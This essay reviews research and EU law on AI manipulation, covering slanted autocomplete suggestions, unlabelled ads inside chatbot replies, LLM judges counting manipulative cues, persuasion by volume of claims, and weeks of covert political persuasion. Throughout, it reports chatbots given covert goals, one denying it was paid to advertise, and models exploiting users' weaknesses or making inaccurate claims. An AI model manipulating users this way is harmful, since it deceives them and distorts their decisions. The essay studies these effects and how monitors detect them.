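- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

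There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban also covers techniques that people recognise but can't resist. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give images flashed during a video as an example of a subliminal technique, but require such a technique to be capable of influencing behaviour. A modern Vicary who used AI to flash a cola advertisement would probably not break Article 5(1)(a), even if the flashes worked, because an extra cola is not a significant harm. The advertisement would still be illegal on television because, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, EU media law already forbids subliminal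 techniques in commercial communications. An inspector can enforce that rule by examining only the advertisement, as with the blacklist in the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority can act before people have suffered harm. According to the guidelines, it is enough that the effects are likely or that the system is capable of producing them. An authority should judge this from the circumstances of the case, existing scientific knowledge, and any information about how the system affects people in real life. It should normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, but it can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.

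A transcript can show that a chatbot lied or exploited a user's fears. In extreme cases, such as a chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide, common knowledge about people is enough to establish that serious harm is likely. In less obvious cases, an authority needs evidence from outside the transcript. The guidelines give the example of a wellness chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. To decide whether the ban applies, the authority would have to judge whether the advice could be expected to make some users exercise this way when they otherwise wouldn't, and whether they could be expected to be seriously harmed.

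A 2026 amendment added bans that depend much less on effects. Since 2 December, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An inspector may need to ask about consent and the system's safeguards, but doesn't have to show that an image changed anyone's behaviour.

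Authorities have had little chance to show how much evidence of manipulation they will require. The EU's AI Office gained 38 staff in July 2026, and the Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks of AI (McNeil, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). But the first test of enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide what counts as a likely effect.

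The history of priming shows that existing scientific knowledge can mislead, even though relying on it is sensible. In 2005 an authority could have cited leading psychologists for the view that a few words about old age make people walk more slowly. A chatbot that used such words would have seemed able to slow its users' walking, which it almost certainly could not do. After so many failed replications, an authority today could make the opposite mistake and assume that people are safe from any influence they don't notice. It might then clear a system like Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which steered players without their knowledge.

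## Writing suggestions and hidden advertisements that users did not notice

An AI writing assistant can shift people's opinions without their noticing, even though they can see its suggestions. It proposes the next words of an email, essay or post as they type. They can accept a suggestion, usually by pressing the tab key, or ignore it and keep typing. Nobody appears to be trying to persuade them, and they decide what goes in the text.

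### An essay about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that opinionated writing suggestions from a language model can change people's views on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that imitated Reddit. A third of the participants wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society for about half of this group, and that it is bad for the others.

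Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Writers without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Compared with this control group, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant that it is bad. These figures are probably odds ratios, which would mean that the favourable assistant raised the share of sentences arguing that social media is good from 28% to about 44%, rather than to 57%.

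The essays alone don't show that anyone's mind changed, because people might accept a suggested sentence they don't believe just to finish a paid task sooner. Jakesch and colleagues therefore asked the writers afterwards whether they thought social media was good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, each in the direction of its suggestions. These effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes.

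Few writers noticed the slant. Among those who already shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and even among those who held the opposite view, only 30% did. The suggestions did not always support the intended side. The judges found that 86% of complete suggested sentences did, but only 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun.

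### Two further experiments and a failed warning

In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two more experiments, with a total of 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

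In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how far each person's opinion moved. The assistant's slanted suggestions favoured the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. People who wrote with these suggestions moved towards the side they favoured, and the control group did not.

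Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers expected people to resist the bias if they knew about it, so in the second experiment they warned some participants before the task and told others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift in their views.

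The effect seems to persist even when writers know about the bias, though they were told about it only in general terms. A writer who hears that an assistant is biased still doesn't know which arguments it is leaving out, or what they would have written without it. The researchers wonder whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion to work. Disclosure has worked better in open conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics cut the average change of belief from 15.3 points to 3.3. Nobody yet knows how long the shift from autocomplete lasts, or whether it grows with months of use.

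### Why the writers' opinions moved

The assistant's arguments may explain part of its effect. Someone who had never considered that a test score might help a bright pupil from an obscure school could find the point convincing. But the list of arguments worked less well than the assistant, so receiving the arguments while writing evidently added something.

Attention may explain part of the difference, since people can skim a list but find it hard to ignore words that appear at the cursor. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, and played back a recording of each session to help them remember. Several said suggestions had arrived while they were still working out what to think. They then stopped asking what their opinion was and began asking the easier question of whether they agreed with the sentence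 on the screen.

Saving effort explains some of the slanted writing. In the 2023 experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 on a scale of opinion from −1 to 1, while those who took four to six minutes differed by 0.20. But saving effort is a poor explanation for the change in people's own views. In the experiment on standardised testing, about 30% of those with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions still shifted. They weren't a random sample, because they had chosen to refuse, but people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the suggestions more than most, which would make the assistant's influence on them look smaller than it was.

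A third possibility is that the writers persuaded themselves. Williams-Ceci mentioned three ways this could happen. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own essay, much as they would infer a stranger's. Or the points they just wrote about may come to mind first when someone asks for their view. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

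The 2023 experiment's records of what people typed provide some evidence for self-persuasion. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the sessions and found that when writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds of their writing about it were about four times as high. When they counted only words the writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Interviews suggest why. One writer accepted a bland sentence about social media connecting people, then felt obliged to explain it and added a personal experience. Others rebutted a suggestion they disliked, so it determined their subject even though it didn't persuade them.

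The users' topics could also have partly shaped the suggestions, because an assistant continues whatever the user has started. Someone who begins a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Random assignment removes some of this doubt, since the favourable and critical assistants led their users to write about noticeably different things. Researchers could isolate the effect of writing by having a second person watch each essay and its suggestions appear, without typing anything. If the writers' opinions moved further than the watchers', writing would be the likely reason.

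### One sentence compared with ten thousand

An example from the second experiment, reported by Science News, shows how little a reviewer can tell from a suggestion alone. A participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view". The assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. No sensible content rule would forbid this suggestion, because it is a familiar legal argument in polite language. The user had also asked for help with an opinion essay and could delete the sentence with one keystroke.

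Suppose an assistant completes "In my view" with an argument against the death penalty 60% of the time and an argument for it 40% of the time. A reviewer who sees one suggestion learns almost nothing, because an even-handed assistant would argue against the death penalty half the time. In ten suggestions, the reviewer would expect six against instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 suggestions, about 6,000 would be against, compared with about 5,000 from an even-handed assistant, and chance would typically change that count by only 50.

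A reviewer can therefore find the slant that users missed by counting how often the assistant's suggestions favor each side. The reviewer should give the assistant the same neutral opening every time, because counts from ordinary use would mix the assistant's slant with its users' opinions. The reviewer also needs a standard of balance that fits the topic, since an even split seems reasonable for the death penalty but would be absurd for whether smoking causes cancer.

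Other patterns can also be seen only by comparing many texts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Each description might look fine to an editor who hadn't read the others. Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

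Counting sentences doesn't show how many people change their minds. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, told Science News that swinging an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If two million people there used the same slanted assistant, a net change in 1% of their votes would be enough. That is a reason for concern, but the experiments surveyed people soon after they wrote, and a shift of half a point on a five-point scale may not change how they vote.

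### Advertisements inside a chatbot's reply

A chatbot can also slip a product into an answer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists AI-related ads or ad trials at Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested how users react to ads written into a chatbot's replies. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. A language model identified the topic and guessed the user's interests and personality. A program then picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic, and the chatbot worked it into its answer. One participant who asked for a teacher's cover letter got a draft in which the applicant enthused about making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool.

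The researchers told 179 people that they were studying the chatbot's personality. They randomly assigned each person to a version with no ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30. Participants spent roughly half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or writing a story. The chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average.

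Most people in the advertising groups noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

An inspector could easily make the same mistake, since a chatbot with no advertisers might recommend Coursera in the same words. Payment makes the sentence an advertisement, but an unlabelled reply doesn't disclose it. To find it, the inspector would need the company's contracts or its hidden instructions to the model. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable alternative, as one participant reported that it said no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise.

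With GPT-4o, people who received unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who received none. Some thought the product links were references. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), an article for the public, warns that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The article's version in Fast Company Middle East adds that many users preferred the replies with ads. But each participant used only one version of the chatbot, so nobody directly compared replies with and without ads, and differences between groups of 30 are uncertain.

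An LLM judge gave the opposite result, scoring replies with ads lower in every category of a standard conversation test. It assessed a smaller model's answers to different questions, and those ads weren't personalised, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, a company that looked only at the judge's scores might conclude that users would dislike the ads. Training a chatbot on users' ratings might instead reward the ads.

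Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads sold anything. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, for example whether the educational service TED-Ed was affordable, but only seven people clicked on any link in a reply. In another 21 comments, participants said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life. These comments are limited evidence that the ads worked, because some of these participants may have seen no ads and the suggestions were mostly about food, exercise and health. A better test would give everyone a voucher at the end and record whether people who had seen the ads spent it on the advertised brand more often than the control group.

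### Why asking people is a weak check

When asked, 34% of writers in the 2023 experiment who shared the assistant's view said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share it. If an assistant raises the share of people who say that social media is good for society from 35% to 45%, it may have changed as few as one in ten people's answers. Most of the writers who denied any influence could therefore have been right, but their denials don't show which ones were.

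Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

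Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions with a theory of what would plausibly influence a choice. Shoppers know that quality matters and can't see why position would. A writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues reasoned similarly, denying any influence because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". The argument is sensible, but people who accepted no suggestions in the later experiment still shifted.

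Psychologists have disputed how widely this conclusion applies. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed data from a related experiment and found signs that participants had some access to those processes. Newell and Shanks suggested that position may have influenced shoppers by making the last pair seem better. A shopper who praised its knit would then have been correctly reporting the immediate reason for the choice.

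Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task, even if their later explanations are unreliable. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of a polarised debate. For writing assistants, both sides could be right. A user who thinks aloud may truthfully say "I'm reading this suggestion and I agree with it" and still have no way of knowing what they would have thought without it.

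People can even defend a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only about 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something brought the figure to no more than 26%. One participant praised the woman's earrings, although the woman in the photograph originally chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall named this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

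A later experiment by Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2018) is closer to autocomplete. They secretly altered some of the participants' answers to a political questionnaire to express the opposite view. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions again, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and some of the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also been invited to argue for the altered answers, which supports the idea that people persuade themselves by producing arguments.

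Some participants probably noticed a swapped photograph and were too polite to mention it, but most people who had missed the swaps said afterwards that they would certainly notice such a trick. A more serious criticism is that the experiment with faces may show poor memory for a choice that hardly mattered. Someone who says "she has a kind smile" may be giving a true reason for liking either woman, so failing to notice the swap doesn't prove that the reason was invented.

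Better questioning also helps. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer help participants recall some of their choices in detail. With this help, participants detected about 80% of the swaps. The replays that Bhat and colleagues used seem to have helped writers remember in the same way. One writer, who had planned to focus on the benefits of social media, recognised while watching the replay that the suggestions had repeatedly been about fake news, mental health and harassment. The writer still didn't regret accepting them, because "they weren't wrong".

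## Counting manipulative phrases compared with measuring changed minds

People's own reports are weak evidence of whether they were influenced, so a developer might look for warning signs in the text instead. A *manipulative cue* is a recognisable tactic that a judge can count, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline. Counting cues would be a convenient way to measure safety if conversations with more cues changed more minds. Tests like *DarkBench* can't show whether they do, so researchers have to count the cues and measure the changes of mind in the same conversations.

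Akbulut and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

### One covert goal, two sets of instructions

Each experiment covered one subject in one country. In the policy experiments, people considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

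The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read the slanted information cards, and the other two chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both chat groups, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for facial recognition. In one, they told the model to pursue that goal with manipulative cues. In the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, and didn't ask it to use cues.

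People who started in the middle of the 0–100 belief scale, or on the side the model or cards favoured, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint. So a move from 49 to 51 could count, while a move from 60 to 79 would not.

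The researchers then offered people a chance to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In finance they could stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments, and in health they could give up bonus money for a trial of their chosen supplement. They could also ask to consult a financial or health adviser. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards.

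### Recognising a cue

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues:

- *appeals to guilt*, which make someone feel that they have acted badly or would do so by not acting
- *appeals to fear*, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones
- *othering and maligning*, which set up an out-group and blame it unfairly
- *doubt in one's environment*, which undermines trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media
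- *doubt in one's perception*, which undermines trust in one's own memory or abilities
- *false promises* of a reward that is very unlikely to come
- *social conformity pressure*, which pushes someone to follow a group's norms
- *false urgency or scarcity*, which hurries a decision

A judge can't recognise some manipulative phrases from the wording alone. For example, a warning that facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests is an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, so the judge needs to know how common such arrests are.

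An LLM judge labelled the replies. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples that academic experts had labelled. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its labels matched those of human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with lay raters, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers see this as evidence in favour of the judge, but 0.15 is very low. It suggests that in borderline cases there may be no settled fact about whether a reply contains a cue.

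A judge's mistakes matter most when cues are rare. Suppose a judge catches every cue but also flags 4% of clean replies. If 5% of replies contain a cue, the judge will flag 8.8% of all replies, and more than 40% of those flags will be false.

### Many more cues, few more changed minds

In the policy conversations, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. If this judge had the imaginary judge's error rate, the true figures would be about 27% and 5%, so the gap is more certain than either number. At the measured rates, if cues occurred independently across replies, 84% of five-reply conversations with the first model would contain at least one, compared with 37% for the second.

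Users rated the two models similarly. They gave the model instructed to manipulate 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the other 3.7, and they found both equally helpful.

The researchers' counts give these percentages for each outcome:

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
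| Signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In the policy experiments, both models did better than the cards on every outcome except donations, and none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two models. The cues could still have a small benefit. Just over 500 people in each chat group could have changed sides, so the observed gap of about 3.4 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 9.5.

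The instruction to use cues had a significant effect on three outcomes elsewhere. In finance, it led more people to strengthen their belief. In health, it led more people to strengthen their belief and more people to change sides. It had no significant effect on what people did in any subject.

The cues may not have caused these three differences. Nobody counted cues in finance or health, because the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The instruction may also have changed the model in other ways. People in the health experiments rated the model told to use cues as more knowledgeable, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 2.8. The other health model did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the conversations dull.

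The cards also make it hard to compare subjects. The model told to use cues had an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening beliefs in finance, relative to the cards, and 1.04 in health. Yet more people strengthened their belief after talking to it about health (59%) than about finance (49%). The odds ratios differ so much because the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were far more convincing than the finance cards. Including a group that had a neutral chat about the subject would have shown how much of the gap between cards and chat came from having a conversation.

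Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined the chat groups with the people who read cards, so they show that people in different countries change their minds and spend their bonuses at different rates, but not that the model influenced them differently.

The experiments tested a single model, in text, with a few dollars at stake, so they can't show whether cues would matter more to someone in a romantic relationship with a chatbot or someone in serious debt.

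### Which cues went with changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with more changes in belief or behaviour. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move towards its position or act on it, but they were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. A single count of all these cues could therefore hide opposite relationships.

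These correlations are exploratory. The researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests, and one test in twenty would look significant by chance even if no cue mattered. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A model may use guilt trips because the user is already resisting, in which case they would correlate with failure to persuade even if they helped a little. Researchers could test whether guilt trips help by randomly assigning people to hear the same argument with or without one.

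The user's replies in a transcript may also give clues about whether they changed their mind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports on 238 people who talked to a manipulative chatbot. The more of their replies went along with the chatbot, the further they tended to move towards its position. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in how far people moved. People who challenged the chatbot's motives changed less overall, but not reliably in one direction. Here too, people may have stopped resisting because they were already starting to agree.

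### Simulated users

A developer who wants thousands of test conversations can have a language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues did this as well, giving the simulated users different levels of expertise and resistance. The judge found cues in 64.5% of replies from the model told to use them and in 22.3% of those from the model with only a covert goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people.

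The researchers think that simulated users probably converse differently from real ones. They also note that simulations allow more adversarial instructions than would be ethical with human participants. If these simulations used such instructions, that could explain part of the gap. The order of the two models stayed the same, so simulations may be good enough to compare versions of a model. But they poorly predicted how often real users would encounter a cue, and ImpactBench's rates could be off in a similar way because it also relied on simulated users.

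### A catalogue of psychological tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that also separated a covert goal from the tactics used to pursue it. The 233 participants imagined being someone who, for example, wanted a fitness tracker or had fallen out with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. One harmful tracker was cheap to buy but needed a costly subscription.

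A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. Two others had the covert goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and their instructions awarded them points for doing so. One of these two also had a catalogue of manipulation tactics from psychology. The researchers compared how often people rated the harmful option above the good one. For purchases, the odds of this were 5.24 times as high with the covert goal alone as with the neutral version, and 7.96 times as high with the catalogue added. For emotional problems, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71.

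The researchers found no clear evidence that the catalogue helped overall, and concluded that the hidden objective is the main danger. But each combination of chatbot and subject had only about 40 people. If 10% of the neutral group had preferred the harmful purchase, the two odds ratios would correspond to 37% and 47%, a substantial difference.

The version without the catalogue involved manipulation too, since its instructions included the user's personality scores and told it to consider the associated weaknesses. The experiment therefore tested whether a list of named tactics has any added effect when a model is already instructed to consider users' weaknesses. The researchers call their findings preliminary because participants were choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose.

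### Counting facts instead of cues

If named tactics add little, the replies must persuade mostly by other means. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for those means in conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from psychology, such as reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than that simple instruction.

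The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A user would therefore see six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

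The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide stronger evidence on the amount of information because they restricted it directly. Unrestricted AI models made about 37 claims per conversation and beat elite debaters, whom the researchers had coached, by 4.1 points. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. The restriction also cut everything else in the replies, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the lost advantage.

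A monitor that checked only for the eight cues would pass most replies of this kind, since citing evidence isn't one of them. A monitor that counted claims would better predict changes of opinion, but it couldn't distinguish a propagandist from a good tutor, who also gives many facts. Checking the claims would help, and users need that help because, in the debater experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

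It is also unclear whether this is rational persuasion. People may weigh each fact, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to them. They may also think the case is strong just because it has many arguments. That last kind of influence would be closer to manipulation, even if every claim were true, but the transcript would look the same in all three cases.

### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

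Most of these studies measured opinions, but people who worry about AI influence often care more about what users do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the welfare of mother pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, the signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

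The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

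With only eight strategies, the results are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The experiments are good evidence that researchers can't assume the most convincing approach will also produce the most action, but weaker evidence that persuasion and action are unrelated.

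A likely explanation is that the chatbot affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. Someone who strongly favours nuclear disarmament can't become much more favourable, but may never have signed a petition. If the chatbot persuaded that person to sign, a study that measured only opinions would record almost no effect.

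Akbulut and colleagues always offered people a petition that matched their final belief, so only those who ended on the model's side could sign for that side. The rise from 34% to about 40% in the petition results may therefore partly repeat the finding about beliefs.

Even real actions can be a poor guide to lasting influence. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI model raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions in the debater and related experiments lasted better, but it shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

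### Why count attempts that fail?

Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues partly to measure process harm, the harm a manipulative attempt does even when it fails. On this view, it matters that a model used a cue in roughly one in eleven replies without being told to manipulate, whatever the effect on users.

The researchers also counted manipulative cues because they might predict success at changing minds and so give early warning of harm. Their results offer little support for this. In the policy experiments, the model without the instruction to manipulate used cues about 70% less often but changed minds almost as often. A developer who achieved the same reduction could fairly claim that their model was more respectful, but not that it influenced people less.

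The moral argument also covers more than the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals, and both of their models had covert goals. A user could read a courteous, accurate and cue-free argument for facial recognition without knowing that the model would have argued for that side whatever the user said. The covert goal was in the model's instructions, so a judge that read only the replies would have had no direct evidence of it.

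## Covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

The participants in Google DeepMind's experiments had agreed to discuss a set subject with a chatbot, so the model could try to persuade them throughout the conversation. People who use a chatbot in daily life mostly ask about other things, such as dinner, a rash or a broken spreadsheet. A chatbot with a hidden political aim would have to wait for a chance to bring up politics.

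Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much such a chatbot can achieve. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

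Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

A reviewer who knew the covert chatbot's instructions would find replies that quietly favoured one side, and might wrongly assume that they were persuading users. Without the instructions, a reviewer might find no slant at all, because the chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. Counting the arguments on each side can expose a biased autocomplete, but this chatbot's arguments would be evenly split if its users were.

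### Why the covert chatbot changed so little

The policy may seldom have come up. Suppose that one user in ten ever mentioned it, and that the covert replies moved those users as far as an open conversation would have. The average across the whole group would then be

0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 standard deviations,

which is almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would be the same if everyone had discussed the policy and moved a tenth as far. In the first case, someone who often talks about politics with a chatbot would be as easy to influence as a participant in a laboratory study. In the second, hardly anyone would be.

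Covert arguments may also be weaker because they have to fit inside an answer to another question. A remark about tariffs in a reply about grocery prices has room for one or two facts, and earlier experiments linked persuasion to the number of facts. But brevity alone probably can't explain a tenfold gap. In their 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was only 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message.

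Users also control where a conversation goes. Someone who gets an unwelcome point about tariffs can ignore it and ask for a recipe, whereas participants in most persuasion experiments have to keep talking for a minimum number of turns. Kalla concludes from this difference that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

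Forgetting could also have contributed. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found only 36% to 42% of the original effect a month after the conversations. The effect of an argument that a user read in the second week may have largely worn off by the eighth.

Researchers could separate rare exposure from weak arguments by comparing only people who brought up the policy, some with the covert chatbot and others with the unmodified one. Comparing covert chatbot users who brought up the policy with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from those who don't.

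### What the small effect leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot like this one can't covertly turn most of its users against a policy in two months. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would typically shift the result by no more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be zero or perhaps three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

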